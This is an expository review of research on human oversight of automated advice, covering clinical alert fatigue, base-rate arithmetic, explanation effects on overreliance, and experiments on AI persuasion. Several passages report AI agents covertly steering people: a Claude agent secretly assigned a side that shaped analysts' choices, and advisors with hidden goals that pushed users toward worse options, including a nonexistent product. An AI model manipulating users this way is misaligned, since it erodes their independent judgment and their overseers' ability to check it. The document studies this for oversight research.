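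Override rates based on computer logs can also be too low. For 182 of the 382 alerts, the log showed that the doctor had dropped the flagged order, but medical records showed that many of these doctors placed the same order again within 48 hours. When Park and colleagues counted these repeat orders as overrides, the override rate in their sample was 92.9%.

Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet. The Seoul figures are a reason to count relevant and irrelevant alerts separately, because otherwise a ward where staff stopped reading alerts altogether could appear to improve.

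### Overload, disbelief and habituation

Clinicians might stop responding to alerts for any of three reasons, each of which suggests a different remedy. They may have too many alerts for the time available, they may have learned from false alarms not to believe alerts, or they may no longer notice a box that always looks the same (habituation).

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for signs of all three in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as the rest, so being busy did not seem to matter. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a given reminder.

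Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for false alarms because nobody could check more than a million alerts by hand. The result is consistent with clinicians learning to disbelieve alerts, but a clinician may also dismiss a repeat because they settled the question the first time.

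To test for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians had already seen thousands of similar reminders, so they may have stopped noticing them before the study began. In an earlier randomized study, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

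*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that the effect of exposure to alerts builds up over time. The study followed one passive alert through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians in Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and it stayed the same while the number of other alerts grew. After adjustment for differences between patients and physicians, those physicians who had seen fewer than 125 non-medication alerts in the previous 90 days responded in 39% of visits, while those who had seen more than 720 responded in 20%.

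Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate was 35% when the depression alert appeared alone and 30% when it appeared alongside three or more others. The average number of other alerts doubled in June 2019, and the response rate then fell gradually over many months. If lack of time during the visit were the main cause, the rate should have fallen at once.

Disbelief and habituation both grow with exposure, so this study can't separate them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) provides further evidence against habituation as the full explanation. It covers alerts that appear when a patient's genetic test suggests trouble with certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend. The alerts were rare, at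 a few hundred a year, and each had a definite reason.

### Why most alerts are false

Staff who doubt an alert may simply be judging its odds correctly. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. A detector finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 9% of the other 990, which is about 89 patients. Only 9 of the roughly 98 alerts are real. The detector is good by most standards, but about ten in eleven of its alerts are false because patients without the condition far outnumber those with it.

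Raising the threshold removes false alerts faster than real ones. The table assumes that the scores of sick and healthy patients form two overlapping bell curves, as in the earlier example.

| Threshold | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Total alerts | Share that are real | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 89 | 98 | 9% | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 37 | 45 | 18% | 2 |
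| High | 6 | 9 | 15 | 40% | 4 |

The high threshold misses three more patients than the low one, but the number staff catch also depends on how they respond to the alerts. If they act on only half of the real alerts at the low threshold, they catch 4.5 patients on average. At the high threshold, they would catch as many by acting on 75% of the real alerts, and more if the shorter list led them to act on a larger share. A threshold chosen without measuring how staff respond may therefore be too low, even when missing a patient is far worse than a false alarm.

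### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have met this problem on a large scale with sepsis, where early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, built a sepsis model into its software. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that independent evaluations found it performed poorly.

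The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement, but the model produced many alerts, and most were still false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence alerts.

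This arithmetic is why a much better model can still produce so many false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector in the table has an AUC of about 0.97, and a model with an AUC of 0.92 that found 9 in 10 cases would flag about 24% of patients without sepsis. Even on a ward where 5% of patients had sepsis, five out of six of that model's alerts would be false. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician in Boston said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

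### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

The clearest success came from showing fewer alerts. In a randomized trial, nine Dutch intensive care units showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*, a news summary. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports shorter stays in intensive care and better monitoring of patients when such a combination was unavoidable. Only five of the units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may come from introducing alerts where there were none.

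Clinicians respond more often to alerts that interrupt them. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) studied 596 neurology clinic visits by patients whom a model had rated at high risk of attempting suicide. They randomly assigned each visit to either a pop-up warning or an icon. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the icon. But the notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits in which clinicians had chosen to do one. Some may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked to clear the screen.

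The trial also illustrates the base-rate problem. The model's average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found none in either group's records. The records may omit attempts treated at other hospitals, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. A few questions about suicide are a small burden, so a false alarm may be acceptable here. It would be less acceptable if each alert led to a course of strong antibiotics.

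A smaller before-and-after study, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), measured whether the decisions themselves improved. After a pop-up about sinus infections replaced a version that had run silently, the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Supportive care changed little, so a general improvement in the clinic is a less likely explanation.

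Stronger interruptions can do harm when the alert is wrong for the patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Some patients got a necessary antibiotic late, and others stopped warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. Across the review, alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 non-randomized studies but in only 8 of 13 randomized trials, so the non-randomized studies, which are weaker evidence, probably overstate the benefit.

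Ranking alerts by severity can help staff decide which ones to read. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level. The levels weren't assigned at random, so the mandatory alerts may have stopped more prescriptions because they were harder to bypass or because they concerned worse prescriptions. The Alabama alerts listed the patient's recorded reaction, but prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others.

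Details about the patient seem to help when staff still read the alert. In Los Angeles, the odds that a physician responded rose by about 5% for each point on the depression score shown at the top of the alert, though physicians may also have noticed for themselves that these patients were more unwell. Clinicians overrode 60% of the genetic alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and 4% when the patient had not. They evidently weighed the warning against the patient's history, although past use without obvious trouble doesn't prove that the drug is safe. Neither study compared the alert with a version that lacked the details.

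Requiring a reason for each override is meant to make people think, but physicians at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common choice was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Physicians gave incorrect allergy information as the reason for only 0.4% of overrides, although most of the patients had taken the drug since the allergy was recorded. The roughly 100,000 reasons therefore gave the hospital very little information for correcting its records.

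In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts, most often saying they would measure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These answers are more specific, but neither study included an alert that required no reason, so we can't tell whether requiring a reason changed any decisions.

### Caveats as alerts

A caveat on AI advice is also an alert, because it warns the overseer of a possible error. Many AI products attach the same caveat to every answer, typically that the system can make mistakes. Its value as evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

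odds that the advice is wrong, given the caveat = odds before seeing it × [P(caveat if wrong) ÷ P(caveat if right)]

If the caveat appears on every answer, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The caveat can still make people more cautious about everything, but the overseer learns nothing about which answers to check.

A selective caveat, by contrast, can help overseers tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose the AI from the worked example, which gets 80 of 100 answers right, adds a caveat to 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. Answers with the caveat are then wrong 60% of the time, and answers without it 10% of the time. A confidence score can help in the same way if it is lower for wrong answers.

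Selective caveats become harder to get right as the AI improves. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians are becoming reviewers of AI output and may grow less vigilant when errors are rare. People who approve the actions of AI agents face a similar problem, called approval fatigue. If the 1,000 patients in the earlier table were 1,000 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, a caveat that appeared on 9 of the 10 errors and on 9% of the sound advice would be a false alarm ten times out of eleven. An overseer who saw it every day would have much the same reason to skip it as the prescribers in Alabama had to click past their allergy alerts.

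## Analysts and screeners given an argument for one option

A hospital alert interrupts a clinician who has already made a decision, whereas an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, often gives its view while the person is still deciding. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomized trial. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts an agent that argued honestly for one side of each decision, with the side chosen by coin flip.

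### How the trial worked

The participants practised causal inference, which means estimating what a programme achieved from data when nobody ran an experiment. All of them worked in Python or R and had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) from the German site KIberblick.

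Each analyst received data from a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. The board had to decide whether to extend or end the service. It wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but did not say how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate, and then a recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
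|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the others changed over the same period. It removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as better soil, but assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the service. The alternative compares the groups directly and corrects for known differences, so its estimate is wrong if the data omit an important one. The choice of weighting depends more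 on what the board cares about. Equal weights show what the service does for a typical member, while weighting by production shows what it does for the cooperative's total output.

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. A coin flip determined which option it would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's views had been assigned.

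Because a coin flip decided which method the agent argued for, any agreement beyond chance had to come from the agent's influence. Without the coin flip, analysts and agent might have agreed because both recognized the better method.

### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trial's main measure was the difference in an option's popularity between analysts whose agent favoured it and those whose agent favoured the alternative, which averaged 72 percentage points. This matches the 86% figure, because an option would get 86% of the choices in the first group and 14% in the second. Assuming no analysts chose an option to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin toss had assigned the agent the other option.

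Neither option was wrong, so this is not overreliance in the strict sense, and the trial can't measure discrimination. It does show how lenient the analysts were. If they followed the agent equally often whichever option it favoured, the formulas from the worked example give an acceptance threshold of about −1.1, compared with −0.4 to −0.5 in the used-car experiment.

The 86% acceptance rate also limits how selective the analysts could have been. If one option in each pair was better, the coin would have assigned the agent the worse one about half the time. Even if the analysts had accepted every argument for a better option, they would have had to accept about 72% of the arguments for worse ones to reach 86% overall.

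They might not have resisted more even if the agent had argued for something clearly worse. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants discussed everyday decisions with an AI advisor. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Advisors with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants called such an advisor helpful, and 78.9% did so when it also used known influence tactics. However, these advisors were not required to be honest (one of the bad options was a product that did not exist), so the result is better evidence about deception than about arguments that are one-sided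 but true.

When the agent disagreed with Anthropic analysts who had already taken a side, the analysts switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with an AI switched much less often, even when it was right. The 60% figure comes from few cases, though, because the agent stated its side first in 77% of the 200 decisions. An analyst had spoken first in at most about 46, and the agent would have agreed with roughly half of those.

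Research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a sample of 50 would reveal only large differences. Expertise did seem to matter in a study described in Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which twenty professionals took a data-science hiring test with an agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's output. The two results are compatible because expertise helps people find mistakes, and the agent in the first study made no mistake to find, since the method it chose was defensible.

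The agent also seems to have improved the work. Eleven further analysts chose to do the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts using the agent. This is weak evidence about the size of the benefit, because the group without AI was small and self-selected. But the difference in quality shows why ordinary quality control would not detect the agent's influence. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors would not flag a defensible choice.

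The agent's instructions probably made it more one-sided than it would normally be, so the trial is better evidence of how people respond to a determined advocate than of how hard Claude usually pushes. Agents without instructions have leanings too, however. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration lets researchers choose measures that suit the early data, but an effect as large as 72 points would appear with almost any reasonable measure. This matters more for the results on the final recommendation, which were borderline.

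### The final recommendation

The side the agent took on the last question, whether to roll out the service or discontinue it, had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent's side had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +35 points, so the direct effect could be zero or large.

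A related test measured whether the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, such as ending the service after finding a gain above the board's threshold. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain (p = 0.110).

But by this stage, the agent had already shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which explains how the assigned sides could affect the recommendations.

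Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5%, in the middle of the board's threshold, and each of the four choices is made by a coin flip that moves it up or down by one point. Of the 16 possible combinations, five put the estimate at 5.5% or more and five put it at 1.5% or less. An analyst who then recommends whatever the estimate implies has reasoned correctly from a number that coin flips largely decided. An overseer who reviews only the last step would see a recommendation that follows from the analysis.

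### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

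新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as calling this classic subliminal manipulation, which is too strong, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts read them. Only the coin flip was hidden. Someone who leaves the agent out of a justification hasn't necessarily forgotten its role. An analyst whom a colleague has convinced to use difference-in-differences will normally explain to the board why the method is suitable, and may not mention the colleague. Also, only 52% of the analysts felt that the recommendation was more their own.

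The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that people's own accounts are a poor measure of an AI's influence. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) draws this conclusion from the trial, and it applies to any workplace that asks staff how far they relied on AI. Human advice and prices have similar effects. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents' judgments as strongly as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and the neighbourhood.

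### Persuaded or just going along

The analysts might have followed the agent because its reasons convinced them. Its arguments were honest, the options were defensible, and most analysts probably had no firm view when the agent gave its argument. If so, they were reasonable to form or change their views in response to a good argument, as they might with a well-informed colleague.

The analysts might also have accepted the agent's choices to get the work done. On 39% of decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The cooperative was fictional, and nobody would lose a subsidy. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes the task as low-stakes and fairly neutral in values, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the agent's bias doesn't conflict with their own.

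Passivity can't be the whole explanation. Even if the analysts followed the agent on every decision where they were passive, they must have followed it on about 77% of the others to reach 86% overall. The repeated arguments fit both readings, since someone who went along without thinking and then had to give reasons would naturally use the agent's.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a political persuasion experiment with 3,160 people that partly tests Lasser's suggestion. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against some participants' existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

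So prior views did not protect people once a conversation was about the policy. The stealthy chatbot may have failed because the topic seldom arose, or because users had no reason to dwell on it. In one respect, Anthropic's analysts were more like the people whose conversations were about the policy, because they had to settle each question the agent argued about to finish the task.

Further experiments could test whether analysts are persuaded by the agent or just going along with it. Some analysts could be given only the agent's preferred option, and others the same option with weak or strong reasons. If analysts are persuaded, strong reasons should move them much more than weak ones, and a bare preference should move them least. If they are going along, all three should work about equally well. Analysts who were persuaded should also make the same choice later on a similar dataset without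 the agent, and be able to defend it against an objection. Higher stakes should reduce going along more than they reduce persuasion.

The remedy depends on why analysts agree with the agent. Those who go along with it without thinking for themselves need time and a reason to do so, while those who have thought carefully about a one-sided argument need to hear the other side. In both cases, a manager can't rely on the analyst's signature as an independent check, because on most decisions the analyst approves what the agent already favoured.

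### Innovation screening with and without written reasons

Every analyst with an agent received arguments, so Anthropic's trial can't show how much the arguments added to a bare recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that made this comparison. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons ("black-box AI"), and others saw a recommendation with a written rationale ("narrative AI"). The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for such projects, according to the Innovation Growth Lab.

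The written reasons made evaluators rely on the AI more. Lane and colleagues call this an oversight paradox, because companies often add explanations to help people check a system's recommendations. They attribute the effect to the mental load of screening many applications quickly, which leaves evaluators little time to check a plausible explanation.

Oversight depends on people overriding the AI when it is wrong, which the researchers call productive overrides. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary on the experiment by the company Okoone, reports that narrative explanations can suppress these overrides. So the added reliance extended to wrong recommendations, as one would expect if the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept advice. Overrides alone can't show whether the explanations also changed people's ability to tell right recommendations from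 wrong ones.

To count productive overrides, someone must also decide which recommendations were wrong. That is straightforward when an application lacks a required document, but for a new idea with no track record, the standard is someone's judgment. If a project is wrongly rejected, no one may ever learn that it would have succeeded. Lane and colleagues also report signs that written explanations led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential, which is more worrying because such mistakes can go unnoticed. An overall error rate would not reveal this effect if the same explanations also helped evaluators screen out many weak applications.

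Earlier versions of the work separate objective criteria, which an evaluator can check against the application, from subjective ones, such as how promising an idea is. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that screeners with AI help rejected more projects, especially on subjective criteria. The AI's written rationales swayed the subjective assessments of screeners at every level of expertise.

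The researchers also tracked mouse movements to see how closely screeners engaged with the AI's advice to reject a project. On objective criteria, closer engagement was associated with more overrides, especially when the AI gave written reasons (Lane, 2025, a later version under the same title). On subjective criteria, it was associated with more agreement with the AI, particularly when the AI gave no reasons (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024).

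This suggests that explanations do not simply make people accept every recommendation. If the rationale is that an application has no working prototype, a screener can look for one and catch the mistake. If the rationale is that the idea lacks novelty, the screener may have nothing definite to look for, and more thought may only make the claim more familiar. However, the researchers did not assign screeners to pay more or less attention, so people's existing doubts about a recommendation may have caused them both to look at it longer and to override it.

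The experiment supports giving recommendations without explanations for fast screening of this kind. It doesn't show that opaque AI is better in general, and Okoone also cautions against that conclusion. An applicant may be entitled to reasons, and an organization may need them to audit its decisions, regardless of how they affect the screener.

### How a true explanation can mislead

The agent in Anthropic's trial had to be honest, and it influenced people by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words. A one-sided case can mislead even when every sentence is true, because whoever makes it chooses which facts to include.

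Suppose there are ten equally weighty points about how to measure farm productivity, five for yield per hectare and five for yield per unit of cost. The analyst knows statistics but is new to farming. The agent favours yield per hectare and explains three of the points for that measure and none for the other. If the agent had happened to favour yield per unit of cost, the same analyst would have heard three true points for that instead.

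A careful listener can correct for this by asking how easily the agent could have made an equally good case for the other option. When both options are defensible, a capable agent can nearly always argue well for either, so hearing a good case for one should barely change the listener's view of which is better. A fact in the argument may still be new to the listener and deserve some weight, but the listener should expect similar facts on the other side.

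The analysts had some excuse for not reasoning this way, because they did not know about the coin flip. An adviser's choice of side is useful evidence when the adviser has weighed both options and is usually right. Outside the trial, an agent's preferences may reflect real knowledge or habits of the model, and repeated agreement can't show which. If ten teams use the same model and measure productivity the same way, their agreement may be little more evidence than one team's result. The researchers warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

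Fluency adds to the problem because people tend to find a claim more believable when it is easy to understand. A well-written argument also saved the analysts work. They had to justify their choices, and the agent had already written a justification for one option. To choose the other, they had to work out the reasons themselves or ask for them. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of fluency. The Anthropic agent argued equally fluently for whichever side it had, and the screening experiment compared written reasons with no reasons, so its evaluators received extra content along with the polished prose.

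An overseer also has to think of the alternative before they can prefer it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and it usually gave its argument before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The pathologists who moved towards an AI's estimate of tumour cells had already made their own estimates, whereas many of the analysts probably had no view of their own to weigh against the agent's argument.

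Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner suggests an easier measure that a user can adopt alone, a file of standing instructions for the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The trial tested none of these changes.

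## Fact-checkers and court staff given evidence they can check

In the innovation-screening experiment, closer attention to the AI's advice was associated with more overrides, but only on criteria that people could check against the application. This pattern fits a theory that explanations reduce overreliance when they reduce the time and mental effort needed to check the answer.

### The maze experiments

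In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this theory in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

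The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. On small and medium mazes, the line had no measurable effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, it clearly reduced overreliance. The theory explains the difference by effort, because a small maze takes little longer to solve than the line takes to follow, while a large one takes much longer. (The researchers had expected the line to help on medium mazes too.)

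The line also made people's final answers on large mazes more accurate. The AI was usually right, so if the line had only made people more suspicious, they would have rejected more correct suggestions too, and accuracy would probably have fallen. The line therefore seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

A second experiment gave the route in words ("left, up, right"). The words held the same information as the line, but readers had to trace each step themselves. They did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. A third experiment made the errors more obvious by stopping the line at the wall or turning it blue beyond that point. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people.

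In one of the other two experiments, raising the bonus for each correct large maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, but by less than the highlighted line did (0.93 compared with 2.47 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models). In the other, participants were willing to give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted line than for written directions.

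Errors were unusually easy to catch in the mazes, because every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible route. An AI that misreads a contract can give plausible reasons with no such visible flaw. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and says new ones may be needed.

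### What makes an answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

Two of their examples explain an AI's answer by highlighting text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

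Some explanations let people check only one kind of answer. A line through a maze proves that a route exists, but a line that hits a wall doesn't prove that no route exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a line to one exit proves very little, and Fok and Weld suspect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. For other questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation can prove the answer in advance.

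On this view, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Faithful explanations help engineers find faults in a model. But a person deciding a single case could confirm Einstein's birthplace from the encyclopedia even if the AI had found the answer some other way.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation produced the same result. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and it is easier to call an explanation verifiable once it has worked. The maze experiments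 are stronger evidence because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took.

### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of this model says that people check when:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from a missed error > effort of checking

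Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors and a missed error loses 100 points. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points. Checking isn't worthwhile if it takes 6 points of effort, but it is if a better explanation cuts the effort to 2. The table shows what happens when one of the other numbers changes.

| Situation | Value of a check | Pays at an effort of 6 | Pays at an effort of 2 |
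|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 5% of the time | 4 | No | Yes |
| AI wrong 1% of the time | 0.8 | No | No |
| AI wrong 5% of the time, but overseer believes 2% | 1.6 (as the overseer sees it) | No | No |
| AI wrong 5% of the time, but overseer bears a quarter of the loss | 1 (to the overseer) | No | No |

The second row shows why better AI can mean less checking. If errors become five times rarer, a check must take a fifth as much effort to be as worthwhile as before. An explanation that made checking easy enough for an older model may therefore not get anyone to check a more accurate one.

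The third row shows that a fluent argument may make checking easier but also convince the overseer that there is less need to check. The fourth concerns who bears the losses from mistakes. A reviewer who approves a wrong debt judgment loses much less than the person whose wages a creditor then takes, so a check can be worthwhile for society but not for the reviewer.

In this model, someone who skips a check and accepts a wrong answer hasn't necessarily been careless. Fok and Weld would likewise judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, not by the outcome.

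The model leaves out the important facts that overseers rarely know the AI's error rate and that a check can also lead them to reject a right answer. But it predicts that people will use evidence more when it takes less effort to reach, and researchers can test this outside mazes.

### Fact-checking with the documents on the screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI, a medium-sized open model, was right on half of them. Each screen showed the AI's verdict, a certainty score and two boxes that participants could click to open the documents behind the verdict. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

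One group got no further explanation. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, which pointed to the passages that supported it. A third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. The last two rows of the table use the formulas from the worked example.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
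|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

All three groups told right advice from wrong about equally well. Participants who saw explanations of the verdict accepted slightly more advice, right or wrong, and those who saw explanations of the uncertainty accepted slightly less, but chance could account for these differences. The uncertainty explanations were meant to reduce overreliance by pointing out inconsistencies, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

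People read less when they had explanations. Without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. People who read less were not measurably worse at telling correct AI output from incorrect output, perhaps because the explanations quoted the passages that mattered. Explanations like these may save effort without improving decisions, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small decline.

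All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The cost model predicts this difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. For example, the explanations here referred to the documents directly, and fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering ordinary questions.

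The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, but self-reports are a weak measure of what influenced them. Asking for more research is also easier than finding the right answer, so not all of these rejections are corrective overrides. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment without adding a second test.

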